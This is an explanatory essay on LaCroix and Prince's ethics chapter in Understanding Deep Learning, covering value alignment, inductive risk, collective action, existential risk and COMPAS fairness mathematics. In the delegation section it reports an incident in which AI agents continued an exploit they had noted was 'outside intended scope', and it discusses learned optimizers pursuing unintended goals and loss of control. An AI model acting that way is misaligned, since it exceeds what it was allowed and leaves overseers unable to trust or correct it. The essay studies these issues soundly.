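# "Deep Learning and Ethics": Chapter 21 of Simon Prince's Understanding Deep Learning

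## What the chapter is and how it is used in teaching

*Deep Learning and Ethics*, by the philosopher Travis LaCroix and the computer scientist Simon J.D. Prince, is the twenty-first and last chapter of Prince's textbook *Understanding Deep Learning* (MIT Press, 2023). Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence behind current chatbots, image generators and face recognition systems. The chapter surveys in about fifteen pages the harms such systems can cause and researchers' responsibility for them.

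The rest of the book is technical. Prince wrote its early chapters for second-year undergraduates in any quantitative subject. In an interview with RBC Borealis, his former employer, he added economists, biologists and climate scientists to the intended audience. The interviewer remarked that an ethics chapter is unusual in this kind of book.

### Authors and versions

Prince was a research director in Montreal at RBC Borealis, the AI research arm of the Royal Bank of Canada, from 2019 until 2021, when he left to write the book. He is now an honorary professor at the University of Bath. He told RBC Borealis that the idea of writing about ethics intimidated him, but that his editor pressed him to do it. He turned to LaCroix, who then taught at Dalhousie University in Canada. By Prince's account, LaCroix essentially wrote the chapter, and Prince reworked it to make it accessible to engineers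 and fit the rest of the book. LaCroix's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists the chapter under LaCroix's name alone.

That division of labour matters because the chapter's framing is one scholar's position in an ongoing debate, while students tend to expect settled matter from a textbook. LaCroix took a doctorate in logic and philosophy of science in 2020, then worked on "ethically aligned" AI at Mila, the Montreal institute, under the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. He has taught at Durham University since 2024, and his staff page there, *Dr Travis LaCroix*, gives value alignment as the primary focus of his work on AI. He published a book on the subject in 2025. Value alignment also organises the first and longest part of the chapter, which cites at least five of LaCroix's own works.

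LaCroix posted a draft of the chapter on the preprint server arXiv on 24 May 2023 and a revision on 20 June. The printed book came out on 5 December. Prince also offers the book as a free PDF, asks readers to report errors, and has since issued corrected versions, including one in August 2024. The chapter still reflects 2023. GPT4 is the newest of OpenAI's GPT models that it discusses, and its authors treat the law on AI and copyright as an open question "at the time of writing". Prince told RBC Borealis that he hoped the book would become a historical document of what people understood in 2023. The date matters little for the chapter's arguments but a good deal for its figures and forecasts.

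### Four terms the chapter takes for granted

The chapter follows twenty others, and LaCroix and Prince use vocabulary from those chapters without explaining it.

A *model* is an equation that turns an input into an output. Prince introduces the idea with a model that predicts a child's height from the child's age. For a ten-year-old, it predicts 139 centimetres. The equation contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, and changing them changes the curve that relates age to height. A deep network is a similar kind of equation with far more parameters, sometimes billions, so nobody can understand how it works by reading through them.

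*Training data* are the examples used to set the model's parameters, in this case a list of real children with their ages and heights. Training searches for the parameters that fit these examples best, as measured by a *loss function*. The loss is a number that training makes as small as possible, and it is a stand-in for what the designers want. If the model predicts 139 centimetres for a child who measures 143, its error is four centimetres. A common loss function squares each error and averages the squares over all the children.

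A *classifier* is a model that sorts inputs into categories. Prince's example takes a restaurant review and returns the probability that the review is positive. Someone then has to choose how high the probability must be before the system acts on it. This choice hardly matters for restaurant reviews, but it can affect who stays in jail when a system estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime.

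A model can cause ethical problems even when its training works as intended. In the book's introduction, Prince imagines a company that trains a model on past salaries. The model will probably predict lower pay for women, because employers paid women less. It fits the data well and its loss is low, but the loss doesn't measure what a fair employer would want. Much of the chapter is about mismatches of this kind.

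### Aim and order

LaCroix and Prince want to express ideas and start conversations in areas that philosophers, political scientists and other social scientists have already studied. They write, "The aim is not to provide advice on being more ethical."

LaCroix and Prince begin with a short history. They date modern deep learning from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 and say that interest in its ethics took several years to develop. In 2013 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, turned down a workshop on fairness because there was too little material. That changed in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a program for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, and Cathy O'Neil published the book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. A 2019 survey by Anna Jobin and colleagues found 84 documents setting out principles for AI ethics, 88% of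 them released since 2016. LaCroix and Prince doubt that such voluntary documents achieve much, and they say the field's response to ethical problems is often reactive.

After this introduction, the chapter discusses value alignment, the problem of making an AI system's objectives match human values. This discussion takes up about a third of the chapter because it includes bias, machines that make moral decisions, and the difficulty of finding out how a system arrives at its outputs. The chapter then covers intentional misuse, with passages on face recognition, weapons and political interference, fraud, and data privacy. Next it describes the side effects of wide adoption: copyright disputes, the loss of human skills and moral judgement as machines take over decisions ("deskilling"), the carbon emissions of training, lost jobs, and the concentration of power in a few large companies.

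The chapter's only extended case study is about a 2018 model whose makers said it could detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces. LaCroix and Prince then turn from AI systems to the people who build them. They argue that scientists' values inevitably enter their work, and that responsible research is a collective action problem, in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each has a reason not to.

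The chapter covers so much in so few pages that most topics get a paragraph or two, and most claims get a sentence and a citation. Readers can use the citations to check the claims. (Elsewhere in the book, Prince mostly puts references in notes at the end of each chapter rather than in the main text.) But the chapter gives the same brief treatment to philosophical arguments, mathematical theorems, laboratory experiments, a consultancy's job forecasts and newspaper reports, so a newcomer could easily think they are all equally well supported.

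LaCroix and Prince close with four points, here in paraphrase:

1. Research in machine learning cannot avoid ethics. Companies have strong incentives to commercialise AI, and industry pays for much academic work, so even theoretical studies may have social effects.
2. Even purely technical decisions can carry values. The view that AI is "just mathematics", and therefore objective, breaks down once people build and deploy a system.
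3. Researchers should question the structures within which AI work takes place. Much of AI ethics looks at particular situations, yet existing social and political institutions may leave no room for a fair algorithm to produce a fair result.
4. Social and ethical problems do not necessarily require technical solutions. Scientists who want to bring about positive change with new technology must take a political and moral position.

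These are hard to read as anything other than advice. LaCroix and Prince also write of an "imperative" to reflect on the moral and social side of one's work, and they suggest involving the communities that a technology will affect and reading outside one's own discipline. In the book's preface, Prince describes the ending as an appeal to practitioners. The disclaimer is more accurate in a narrower sense. On most questions, LaCroix and Prince press researchers to think about right conduct without telling them what it is; at one point they write of "doing the right thing, whatever that may comprise". In the case study, however, they do take a position, concluding that the face model does nothing to benefit LGBTQ+ people.

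### Problems, notebooks and the appeal to students

If the chapter's purpose is conversation, the thirteen problems at the end are meant to prompt it. They have no right answers, which makes them very different from the exercises in the rest of the book. In the chapter just before, for example, Prince asks how many possible images there are for each example in a large training set, given only ten brightness levels per colour value, and the answer is a number with more than 150,000 digits. In the ethics chapter, LaCroix and Prince ask whether a computer scientist who publishes a paper on AI, or puts code in a public repository, is responsible for its later misuse. They also ask for arguments for and against the open-source culture of deep learning research. In a more applied problem, a university uses data on past students to build a model that predicts "student success", and the reader has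 to work out how bias might enter at each stage, from the statement of the problem to deployment.

Four of the problems are on value alignment, four on misuse and three on side effects. One on collective action concerns the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments, and another is on the closing points. The case study and the section on values in science have none, which is a pity, because engineering students would probably most want to dispute the claim that science cannot be free of values. Two programming notebooks also go with the chapter, one on reducing bias and one on explaining a model's outputs.

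Section 1.4, in the book's introduction, is a separate primer on ethics of about two pages. It covers five concerns, and only existential risk lacks its own section in the closing chapter. Prince gives advice more readily in the primer than in that chapter. He encourages professors who teach from the book to raise ethical issues in class, and tells students whose professors don't to "lobby your professor to make this happen". He says readers who work in companies should scrutinise their employer's values, and help to change them or leave if they fall short.

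### What two courses assign

Two published syllabi show how courses can handle the chapter. Nipun Batra teaches a deep learning course with Prince's book as the primary text. Batra's online reading map, *Syllabus · UDL mapping*, pairs 24 lectures and an opening primer with readings. It draws on fourteen of the book's 21 chapters but leaves out Chapter 21. It lists Chapter 1 for the first lecture, so a student who does all the reading will see Prince's call to lobby the professor at the start of the course.

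Batra's lecture "Alignment & Fine-tuning" uses readings from outside the book on techniques for adjusting a trained language model, including ways to fit it to human preferences. Batra lists the topic among those the book does not cover, which is correct if alignment means a stage in building a chatbot, as it does in his course. LaCroix and Prince use the word for a general problem that arises whenever people hand a task to a machine. A student could attend Batra's lecture without encountering the question of whose values the machine should follow.

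The second syllabus, the *Schedule* (2025) of a spring course called DL4DS, follows the book even more closely. Its suggested readings include chapters 1 to 15, 17 and 18. They omit chapter 16, on a family of generative models, and the last three chapters, on reinforcement learning, why deep learning works, and ethics.

Both courses skip the ethics chapter, but they also skip two neighbouring chapters, which suggests that the omission may have as much to do with the chapter's position at the back of the book as with its subject. Courses that follow a long textbook in order tend to run out of weeks. This explains the DL4DS schedule better than Batra's, since Batra had room at the end for lectures on efficient inference and AI agents, based on other material. Two syllabi are far too few to show how widely teachers use the chapter, and reading lists don't show everything that happens in a classroom.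 Some universities also teach the subject in a separate module, as LaCroix did at Durham in autumn 2025 with "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Data Science".

Placing ethics earlier in the book might not be enough to keep it in the course. The teaching organisation fast.ai covers data ethics in chapter 3 of its own deep learning textbook, but the matching lesson on the course website, *Bonus: Data ethics*, is now outside the numbered sequence. Rachel Thomas, the first director of the University of San Francisco's Center for Applied Data Ethics, recorded it in 2020 for an earlier edition of the course. She teaches mainly through case studies, whereas LaCroix and Prince include only one and rely more on concepts from philosophy. Students can skip either her lesson or their chapter and still finish the technical material. Skipping the ethical questions would be harder if they were part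 of the lessons on data, loss functions and evaluation.

The chapter cites an experiment that bears on whether such teaching changes what developers do. McNamara and colleagues (2018) tested, in a controlled study, whether the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society for computing, changes software developers' decisions.

LaCroix and Prince cite the test and two other works where they cast doubt on voluntary agreements about responsible AI. The test is only loosely relevant, since it concerned developers' decisions at work, while organisations sign the agreements. It also tested a code of ethics rather than a chapter of arguments and open questions, so it cannot settle whether discussing such questions for a term would change anyone's decisions.

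## Conceptual arguments: alignment, values in science and collective action

Experiments can do little to settle the philosophical parts of the chapter, but readers can check whether the premises are true and the conclusions follow. Value alignment comes first and is the most important. LaCroix and Prince see three difficulties in it: people struggle to state their values completely and correctly, designers struggle to turn those values into an objective for a model, and the model may not learn to carry out that objective.

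### Outer and inner alignment

*Outer alignment* concerns whether the loss function captures what the designers want. If it doesn't, the system can lower its loss without doing what they meant. LaCroix and Prince give the example of a program that learns chess by trial and reward. If the designers want it to win but reward it for capturing pieces, it may capture many pieces and draw many games.

*Inner alignment* concerns failures that can occur even when the loss function is right. Suppose the designers of a chess program reward only wins but let it practise only against weak players. It may learn reckless attacks that fail against a good opponent. The reward is correct, but the practice games are unrepresentative. LaCroix and Prince name this as one of two causes of inner misalignment. The other is that training may settle on a mediocre set of parameters because it never finds the best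 one.

LaCroix and Prince take this pair of ideas from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), whose *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* uses "inner alignment" much more narrowly. There, the problem arises only if the trained network is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Image classifiers generally do not search in this way. When a network does, its internal objective may differ from the one its designers used in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and both objectives produce the same behaviour until the agent meets a maze with blue doors. If it learned to seek red things, it will then use its skill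 at navigating mazes to reach the wrong place.

That expertise makes the first case worrying. A chess program with mediocre parameters merely plays badly, and better training may fix it. Under the chapter's definition, both cases are failures of inner alignment, and so is a classifier's mistake on a kind of photograph that its training data lacked. Hubinger and colleagues also note that designers would have no inner alignment problem if they could prevent learned optimizers from arising at all, a solution that makes little sense under the chapter's broader definition.

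LaCroix and Prince borrow another division from the philosopher Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). The technical part is how to build values into a system so that it reliably acts on them, and the normative part is which values to build in. Chess involves only the technical part because everybody agrees that the aim is to win, while a hiring program involves both because people disagree about what employers owe applicants. LaCroix and Prince accept that the normative question may have no single answer, but they add that the values should represent everyone and not just culturally dominant groups, which is itself a demanding normative answer. LaCroix later explained the difficulty in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026). The more people one tries to include, the less they all agree on, until only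 abstractions such as justice and welfare remain, and those are too vague to serve as a model's objective.

### Alignment as a problem of delegation

LaCroix's contribution is to treat alignment as a case of the principal-agent problem, a problem studied in economics that can arise when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent). For example, a car owner takes a badly running car to a mechanic, who says several parts need replacing. The mechanic may want to sell parts, and the owner can't tell whether the car needs them. With AI, a human is the principal and the system is the agent. In *Deep Learning and Ethics*, LaCroix and Prince trace problems to misspecified objectives or to an informational asymmetry, in which the agent has information relevant to the task that the principal lacks.

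*The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) relies on a standard result from economics: a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that makes the agent act just as the principal would, even if the two want different things. So a conflict of interest is not enough to cause an alignment problem. Nor is it necessary. Suppose one player picks a number and both win a prize if the other guesses it. Their interests coincide, but the guesser will usually be wrong.

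LaCroix concluded in 2022 that asymmetric information is the real cause of alignment problems. By 2026 LaCroix had changed position, arguing that a bad objective can cause misalignment by itself, because a machine has no values of its own, only the objective its designers wrote, and nobody can write that objective down completely. The revision seems right. If designers discover that they have been rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, they know exactly what is wrong, but the program will keep capturing pieces until somebody retrains it.

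LaCroix developed the view at book length in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (2025). He gave a chapter each to objectives and information and added another source of problems, the variety of principals. Developers, owners, users and bystanders want and know different things, so a system can suit some of them and fail others. He classed bias as a problem of objectives, opacity as a problem of information, and privacy, sustainability and accountability as problems of principals.

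In *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, the philosopher of science Nyrup (2026) fully accepts the part about objectives. He doubts that the part about information is closely analogous to economics. A mechanic knows more than the car owner about the mechanic's own work, but an AI system need not have any information about its own behaviour, and assuming it does invites anthropomorphism. On principals, he imagines a child who never used the technology and dies in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips. For Nyrup, part of the injustice is that she had no place in any delegation, so it makes little sense to describe her death as a problem of delegation. He would reserve the name "value alignment problem" for misspecified objectives.

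His point about information applies better to some AI systems than to others. Some now carry out long tasks by themselves and produce written reasoning as they work. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a hacking incident, investigated by the evaluation organisation METR, in which such systems continued an attack after noting that it was unintended. One stated that the exploit was "outside intended scope", but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Someone who saw only the outcome would not have known this, which makes it an informational asymmetry in the economists' sense. The analogy is weaker for the parameters of an image classifier, because nobody, including the classifier, has the relevant information. The chapter discusses opacity mainly in this second setting.

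The case also determines whether the structural view explains bias or only relabels it. LaCroix gives a good example from predictive policing. A police force wants less crime, but nobody can observe future crime, so the designers train a model on past arrests. Arrests partly reflect where the police have patrolled. The model sends officers back to the same districts, they make more arrests there, and the new data seem to confirm the prediction. Here the gap between the measure (arrests) and the aim (less crime) explains the bias, and the designers can see what to fix.

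Suppose an employer is content to hire fewer women and uses a program that selects fewer of them. The program's objective is what the employer wants. If the employer also knows how the program works, neither of the chapter's two conditions holds, yet the bias is as bad as before. One could treat the rejected applicants as further principals, as the 2025 book would allow, but that depends on a prior judgement that their interests matter. In cases like this, the view is mostly a new label for the problem. It is more useful for opacity, where it at least gives a reason to care, because a principal who can't check a system's work can't tell whether it is meeting the objective.

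Großmann also warns that if people treat every harmful outcome as evidence of misalignment, the word becomes a catch-all for failure and nobody can test whether it applies. Großmann wants them to specify the alignment target in advance. LaCroix's closest thing to a testable claim is the "scaling hypothesis" that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more varied people. Testing it would first require a measure of alignment that doesn't simply count harms.

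### Values in science

LaCroix and Prince next discuss researchers' values. The *value-free ideal* is the view that moral and political values should not influence how scientists gather evidence and accept hypotheses. It allows values to influence the choice of research problems and the use of results, where hardly anyone denies their role. They argue that values also enter into gathering evidence and accepting hypotheses, mainly because of *inductive risk*, the risk of harm from accepting a false conclusion or rejecting a true one.

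Their argument starts from the fact that training data cover a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and nothing guarantees that the model is right on the rest. Any prediction may therefore be wrong, however much data went into training. Somebody still has to decide whether to act on it, and the evidence alone doesn't determine how sure they need to be, because that depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

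Elementary decision theory makes the step exact. Take a program that looks for tumours in scans, and let *p* be the probability that a positive verdict is right. Write C_FP for the cost of wrongly accepting the verdict (a false positive) and C_FN for the cost of wrongly rejecting it (a false negative). Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and rejecting has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Accepting is the better choice when

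*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed tumour is nine times as bad as a needless follow-up, the threshold is 0.1, so a doctor should follow up even when the chance of a tumour is only 20%. If the needless follow-up is nine times as bad instead, the threshold rises to 0.9 for the same scan. A programmer who sets the threshold at 0.5 out of habit has still assumed that the two mistakes are equally bad.

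LaCroix and Prince write loosely that accepting a prediction means judging the risks of wrong acceptance to be lower than those of wrong rejection. By the formula, this is true if "risk" means probability times harm, but not if it means harm alone. Even if a wrong acceptance would do nine times as much harm as a wrong rejection, one should still accept a prediction that is 95% likely to be right.

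The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the best-known reply in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report the probabilities and leave the decisions to others. The same hypothesis may bear on many decisions with different consequences, so no single threshold for accepting it could suit them all. Classifiers seem well suited to this division of labour, since they output a probability and a hospital can set its own threshold.

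Richard Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's proposal in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.2 accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 0.2, and must decide whether the evidence for it is strong enough. One can reply that being 20% confident of something is different from accepting a claim about one's confidence. This reply may work for a person's private beliefs, but it is harder to defend for a commercial model, because its developers have to decide when they have tested its probabilities enough to release it, and how much testing is enough depends on what is at stake. Under Jeffrey's proposal, the user can make most of the value judgement, but the developers still have to make some of it.

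LaCroix and Prince conclude more broadly that machine learning models are "deeply value-laden", and they direct this at researchers who think algorithms are more objective than human decision-makers. Inductive risk doesn't fully support that conclusion. Doctors and judges face it too, so it gives no reason to prefer them to a machine, and outsiders can at least ask for a program's threshold and dispute it. LaCroix and Prince also cite a study by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, who found that few machine learning papers discuss societal need and fewer still discuss possible harms. But that is mostly evidence about how researchers choose and justify their problems, and the value-free ideal already allows values there. The argument from inductive risk does refute the claim that AI is "just mathematics" and so spares its users value judgments.

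### Responsible research as a collective action problem

A researcher who accepts all this may still find that acting on it is a burden that rivals don't take on. LaCroix and Prince therefore call responsible research a collective action problem. They give no model of it, but an earlier paper that LaCroix co-wrote does. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020; published in *Synthese* in 2022) models 100 researchers in groups of up to twenty, such as laboratories. Each researcher starts with an endowment of 1 and either follows an ethical norm, at a cost, or ignores it at no cost. If too few members of a group follow the norm, there is some probability that everyone in it loses part of their endowment. The model uses the probability and size of the loss as the researchers perceive them.

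Suppose a group of ten needs five cooperators, cooperating has a cost of 0.1, and each member has an expected loss of 0.5 if the group fails. When five cooperate, each of them ends up with 0.9 and each of the others with 1. When only four do, the cooperators end up with 0.4 and the others with 0.5. Free riders always do better than cooperators in the same group, by exactly the cost of cooperating. But if four others cooperate, a fifth person gets 0.9 by cooperating and 0.5 by not, and so is better off cooperating. Whether cooperation benefits an individual therefore depends largely on how often one person's choice decides the outcome.

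Strategies then spread by imitation. Pairs of researchers meet at random, and one may copy the other's strategy. Copying is more likely the higher the average payoff of the other's strategy is relative to their own. At the setting LaCroix and Mohseni use, a researcher whose strategy has an average payoff 0.1 lower than the other's switches about 62% of the time. Researchers also occasionally switch at random, which represents experiment or error. In the long run the population usually spends most of its time either near universal defection or in a mixture of cooperators and defectors, and conditions that favour universal cooperation are rare.

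Cooperation is more likely when it requires little sacrifice, when groups are small and when people expect more harm from failure. Group size has a surprisingly large effect, since a researcher alone in a group decides the outcome, but one member of a huge group has about as much influence as one voter in a national election. LaCroix and Mohseni therefore recommend aiming agreements at single laboratories or professional bodies, letting people join freely, and proposing norms one at a time. They add that overstating the consequences of failure may do less harm than understating them, which is in tension with the chapter's plea not to overstate what AI can do. LaCroix and Prince include none of these recommendations in the chapter's discussion of collective action, and suggest responsible communication and greater diversity instead.

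The advice about small groups is seriously limited because, in the model, a group that fails hurts only its own members. A laboratory that releases a dangerous system may hurt everyone, including people in groups that behaved well, in which case the relevant group is again the whole population. In the model, people who promise to cooperate also always do so. LaCroix and Mohseni present their results as tentative hypotheses that need evidence.

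Problem 21.12 in the chapter is a test case for the model. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Under the model, this seems unlikely to have worked. Only a few labs could train such systems, which helps, but the letter asked all of them to pause, and a lab that paused alone would have lost ground to its rivals. Researchers also disagreed about the danger. The only reading that LaCroix and Prince list for the problem is a statement by Timnit Gebru and three colleagues, who objected that the letter focused on hypothetical future risks and neglected harms that AI companies were already causing.

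No leading lab announced a pause in response to the letter. That fits the model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the labs disagreed with the letter and would not have wanted a pause even if all the others had joined. In that case, they had no collective action problem to solve.

A pause would also have required a way to determine which systems were more powerful than GPT-4. Whatever measure the labs chose, one of them might have technically complied with the limit while defeating its purpose. LaCroix and Mohseni's model can't represent such a lab, because everyone in it either cooperates or doesn't.

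### Existential risk

The pause letter is the closest the chapter comes to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Prince discusses the subject only in one paragraph of section 1.4. He says the major existential risks all result from technology, and names climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. He adds that modern transport, agriculture and construction have made pandemics more likely and faster to spread. Because AI brings new risks, he argues that people should be very cautious about building systems more capable than themselves. He says that at best such systems will put vast power in the hands of their owners, and at worst nobody will be able to control them or even understand their motives.

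Taken literally, the opening statement is false. A large asteroid or a supervolcano could threaten humanity, and technology causes neither. Pandemics are also far older than industry, even if industry has made them worse. A weaker version is easier to defend. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the total natural existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 10,000, and the risk from unaligned AI alone at about 1 in 10. Both figures are his own judgement, but the first has some support because humanity has survived natural hazards for about 200,000 years, while there is no comparable record for AI.

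Even the weaker version does little to support Prince's conclusion, because most technologies have never endangered the species. The case for caution rests on the claim that people may be unable to control or understand such systems, and Prince cites a book by the physicist Max Tegmark for this claim without giving an argument. The closing chapter contains the ideas needed for one. Designers may misspecify a system's objective, or the system may learn an objective that differs from theirs, and the system may be too opaque for them to check. LaCroix's 2022 paper counted loss of control over a superintelligent system as an alignment problem. But his 2025 book leaves superintelligence to an appendix, and Nyrup reads the book as trying to separate alignment from such hypothetical systems and connect it to harms that AI is already causing, so the chapter probably leaves out existential risk deliberately.

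## Mathematical results and algorithms: fairness and explanation

The chapter's passages on bias and opacity rely on mathematics, so readers can check much of them by hand. COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending, is a good test case. Its exposure in 2016 drew attention to AI ethics. Northpointe sold the program to courts across the United States. COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, and Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

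ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* checks the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 against criminal records of new arrests within two years. It treats any score above 4 as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| High scores among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
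| Low scores among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Share of high scorers who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high score. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later identified a mistake in the dataset that inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also distorts the last row of the table, but it hardly affects the two error rates, so the main finding stands.

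### Where bias enters

LaCroix and Prince list four points at which bias can enter a system, starting with the specification of the problem. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but here, as in predictive policing, the measure used is arrests. ProPublica counted arrests, and so did Northpointe when it tested the program. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, adds that the definition of risk in such programs leaves out the harm that detention does to defendants and their communities.

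Data can introduce bias in two ways. First, a dataset may be unrepresentative. LaCroix and Prince mention PULSE, a program that sharpens blurred faces. Its makers trained it mostly on photographs of white celebrities, and it turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into an image of a white man. More varied training photographs might fix that. Second, a dataset may be a complete and accurate record of an unequal society. Police in the United States have stopped and jailed Black people more often than white people, and a larger sample of the same records would contain the same pattern.

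Bias can also enter during modelling and validation, when somebody chooses how to measure fairness, and during deployment. The chapter's example of bias in deployment is a language model whose published output ends up in the training data of later models. COMPAS is a more troubling example, because a high score may help cause the reoffending it predicts. Green cites evidence that pretrial detention makes conviction more likely, reduces later employment and increases the long-term tendency to commit crime.

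Deleting race from the inputs, which LaCroix and Prince call "fairness through unawareness", can achieve little, as COMPAS shows. Its questionnaire does not ask about race, but other inputs carry much of the same information. In a segregated city, for example, a model can largely infer people's race from their addresses.

Ignoring group membership can also make predictions worse for a group's members. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. A judge who read the label the same way for both sexes would have overestimated the women's risk. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

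### Two definitions that conflict

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about what fairness means. ProPublica objected that COMPAS violates *separation*, which requires that the prediction not depend on group membership once the true outcome is given. For a yes-or-no prediction, this means that each group has the same *false positive rate* (the share of non-reoffenders with a high score) and the same *false negative rate* (the share of reoffenders with a low score). Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfies *predictive parity*, which means that a positive prediction is equally likely to be correct in every group. Both claims about the numbers were at least roughly correct.

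Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why an imperfect program generally cannot satisfy both. Her proof is a single equation:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The *base rate*, *p*, is the share of the group who reoffend. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of high scorers who reoffend, so predictive parity means equal PPV across groups.

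The equation follows from counting people. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.5, a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3, 500 people reoffend and the program gives 350 of them a high score. Those 350 must make up 70% of all high scorers, so there are 500 high scorers, 150 of whom do not reoffend. The group has 500 non-reoffenders, so the false positive rate is 150/500, or 0.30.

A second group of 1,000 people has a base rate of 0.2 and the same PPV and FNR. Of the 200 who reoffend, 140 get a high score. The group has 200 high scorers, so 60 of them are mistakes. Those 60 are among the 800 people who don't reoffend, which makes the false positive rate 0.075. People who don't reoffend are therefore four times as likely to get a high score in the first group as in the second, even though the program is equally precise for both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders.

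Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 0.075 while keeping predictive parity would require giving far fewer of its members a high score. Its false negative rate would then rise from 0.3 to 0.825, so separation would still fail.

If COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for white defendants as for black defendants, the equation would put the white false positive rate at about 27%, close to the actual 23%. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for most of the gap that ProPublica found. Some critics said ProPublica had set the cutoff for a high score too low, but Chouldechova found that a large gap remains with a cutoff of 7.

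This does not make COMPAS fair. Every number in the calculation depends on arrests, and if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the measured base rates will differ even if the true ones do not. A designer can still compromise by accepting a small violation of each criterion. The two criteria are also compatible if the predictions are perfect or the base rates are equal, so LaCroix and Prince are too sweeping when they call such definitions "logically inconsistent", although both exceptions are rare in practice.

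The theorem also doesn't establish which errors matter most, because that depends on what happens to people with high scores. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which a high score brings a longer penalty. If the policy added ten months, then at ProPublica's error rates black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two months more, on average, than white defendants who would not. If a high score instead brought a place on a support programme, false negatives would be the main worry, and white defendants would miss out more often.

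### Green's answer

LaCroix and Prince respond to the conflict in one sentence. Following Green, they call for evaluating whether algorithms promote justice in practice. Green's best argument is that a program that predicted reoffending perfectly would satisfy both criteria but still send a larger share of black defendants to jail, because a larger share would reoffend. He attributes that difference to past and present discrimination, not only to biased policing. In his view, detaining people on this basis punishes communities for conditions that others imposed on them.

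He therefore looks beyond the decision itself. Governments can reduce differences in risk, for instance through education, welfare and housing, and can make a high-risk label less damaging. Several jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention for people arrested for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and observed no increase in reoffending. Algorithms have a smaller part in these reforms, such as speeding up the clearing of criminal records in some states.

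The example of the perfect program is a convincing reason not to treat either criterion as sufficient for justice. But Green achieves less than his title suggests. Social reform takes years, and meanwhile judges have to decide whom to release. Chouldechova's equation still applies to any program they use, and to a program that allocates support if there are too few places for everyone who needs one. Green's reforms would make the conflict matter less, which would be very valuable, but the conflict would disappear only if base rates became equal.

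### Correcting a biased model

LaCroix and Prince summarise the technical remedies in a figure with four stages. During data collection, designers can look for missing groups or kinds of information and gather more data. During pre-processing, they can alter the inputs or the recorded outcomes before training.

During *training*, developers can add a penalty for unfairness to the loss function, so that the model minimises its prediction error plus a multiple of the gap between groups. A larger multiple gives fairness more weight relative to accuracy. They can also impose fairness as a strict constraint, or train a second model to guess people's group from the first model's output and penalise the first model whenever the guess is correct. Finally, in *post-processing*, they can leave the trained model unchanged and adjust the score thresholds used to make decisions.

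Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, illustrate thresholds with an imaginary bank. It earns $300 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $700 on a default. Lending pays only if the probability of repayment is above 0.7, by the same calculation that gave the threshold for tumour scans. The applicants are "blue" or "orange". Both groups repay equally often, but their credit scores have different distributions. The bank can choose among four policies:

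- **Maximum profit:** the bank picks the most profitable threshold for each group, and blue applicants need a higher score.
- **Group unaware:** everyone faces the same threshold. Orange applicants get fewer loans, even though they are just as likely to repay.
- **Demographic parity:** the bank lends to the same share of each group, but creditworthy blue applicants are now less likely to get a loan than creditworthy orange ones.
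- **Equal opportunity:** among people who would repay, the same share of each group gets a loan.

Equal opportunity equalises only one of the two error rates that separation equalises. In this example it is almost as profitable as demographic parity. Hardt and two colleagues proved that, for essentially any scoring system, thresholds that meet any of these criteria can be found efficiently. This helps an organisation that has bought a scoring system and cannot retrain it. The example is easier than COMPAS, however, because the two groups have the same base rate. The bank mainly has to correct for the same score meaning different things in different groups.

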